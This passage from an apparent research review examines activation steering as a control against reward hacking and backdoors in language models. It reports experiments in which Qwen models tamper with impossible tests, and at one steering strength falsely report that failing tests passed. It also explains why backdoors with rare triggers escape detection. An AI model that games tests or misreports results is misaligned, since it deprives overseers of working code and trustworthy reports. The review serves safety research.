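*Breaking Bad* (Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) reports a more direct test, on reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the intended task. The researchers suspected that models cheat when a task is going badly. They had three open models write 1,774 stories about everyday tasks going well or badly, none involving cheating, and took the difference in mean activations between the two kinds of story as a "task badness" direction. They then gave the models programming problems with tests that contradict each other, so no honest solution can pass. In Qwen3.6-27B, the activations' component along the task badness direction rose over the ten turns before the model tampered with the tests.

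They also subtracted the direction while Qwen worked on one such problem. The strength is a fraction of the length of the residual-stream vector, and the last column covers only runs that did not cheat:

| Strength subtracted | Runs that cheated | Replies that pointed out the contradiction after a failed test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | – |
| 0.125 | 83% | – |
| 0.25 | 39% | 99% |
| 0.375 | 10% | 54% |
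| 0.5 | 0% | 10% |

At a strength of 0.25, the model still recognised that the tests were impossible but kept trying honest fixes for longer. At 0.5 it never cheated, but in 13 of 20 runs it repeatedly reported that failing tests had passed. An operator who tracked only the rate of cheating would have chosen 0.5, the worst setting, and missed these false reports, which may be harder to notice than cheating.

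This experiment does well on the condition about new inputs, because the direction came from everyday stories and worked on an agent writing code. Adding the direction on a second problem raised cheating from 41% to 87%, so steering can both raise and lower cheating. But these results come from two problems and one model. In GPT-OSS-20B, the component was no higher in runs that cheated than in runs that failed honestly. In Qwen, the component's natural rise before cheating was only about a tenth as large as a push of 0.25, so effective steering may take the model well outside its usual range.

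Meek and colleagues studied much longer runs of Qwen3.5-27B, averaging about 80,000 tokens. They built one vector from passages in which the model decided to cheat and another from passages in which it decided not to. The two had a cosine similarity of 0.35, perhaps because both reflect that the model is about to act. They therefore subtracted one from the other to isolate the difference, and used activation capping to intervene only when the activation's component along the resulting direction was unusually high. They report that this substantially reduced cheating with little loss of ability, and that directions from programming tasks also reduced cheating in other domains. A shared control would need to transfer in this way, but these results cover only one kind of failure.

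Other papers are more cautious about using such directions as safeguards. *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* (2026) describes an experiment that subtracts a reward-hacking direction during agent runs, and presents it as a way to probe the model rather than a complete remedy. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) tracks during training the directions for shortcuts, deception and awareness of being evaluated, to see how they relate to reward hacking. Tracking a direction can reveal a correlation, but it does not show that an operator could use the direction to stop an agent from deceiving people.

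These tests cover only some kinds of unauthorised action. The agents in *Breaking Bad* edited files despite instructions not to, which is a small breach of their authority. None of the experiments measured whether steering keeps an agent from attacking outside systems or joining other agents in doing so. Showing that one direction reduces both test tampering and intrusions would support a shared control for agents much better than more tests on programming problems.

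### Failures without a standing direction

Some failures may have no direction that could correct them in ordinary use. The simplest case is missing knowledge. If a model has never learned that two drugs interact dangerously, a steering vector is unlikely to supply the fact. Steering might still make the model respond that it does not have the answer, since steering can affect whether models refuse unanswerable questions. That would replace a confident error with an unhelpful answer, which is often better, but the model would still lack the fact.

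A model may also have a direction for a behaviour but apply it to the wrong inputs. Suppose it refuses any request with a danger score above 4.5, and gives a harmful request a score of 4 and a harmless one a score of 5. Adding 1 to every score makes it refuse both, and subtracting 1 makes it answer both. No constant shift can correct both mistakes, because the harmless request would still score higher than the harmful one. The refusal directions that Joad and colleagues studied had this limitation. A sycophancy direction might have it too, in a model that does not distinguish a justified correction from mere pressure.

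Behaviour that appears only under a trigger is a different problem, because it may well have a direction that nobody has had a chance to find. The rank-one backdoors described earlier wrote along a single direction but almost never fired without their trigger words. If a trigger occurs in one of every 10,000 prompts, a sample of 1,000 prompts has about a 10% chance of containing it, so a difference in means from that sample would probably contain no trace of the behaviour. Once someone knew the direction, capping would suit this kind of behaviour well, because capping leaves ordinary activations unchanged.

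A general control might also stop a triggered failure that nobody has discovered, if the trigger works through a mechanism the control covers. For instance, a backdoor might make a model answer harmful requests by lowering the component of its activations along the refusal direction, and keeping that component above a minimum could then block the backdoor. But there is no obvious reason why a backdoor that inserts a subtle error into financial software would involve the refusal direction or a persona direction. Researchers could test how far this protection extends by planting backdoors for many kinds of failure and counting how many a fixed set of controls suppresses.
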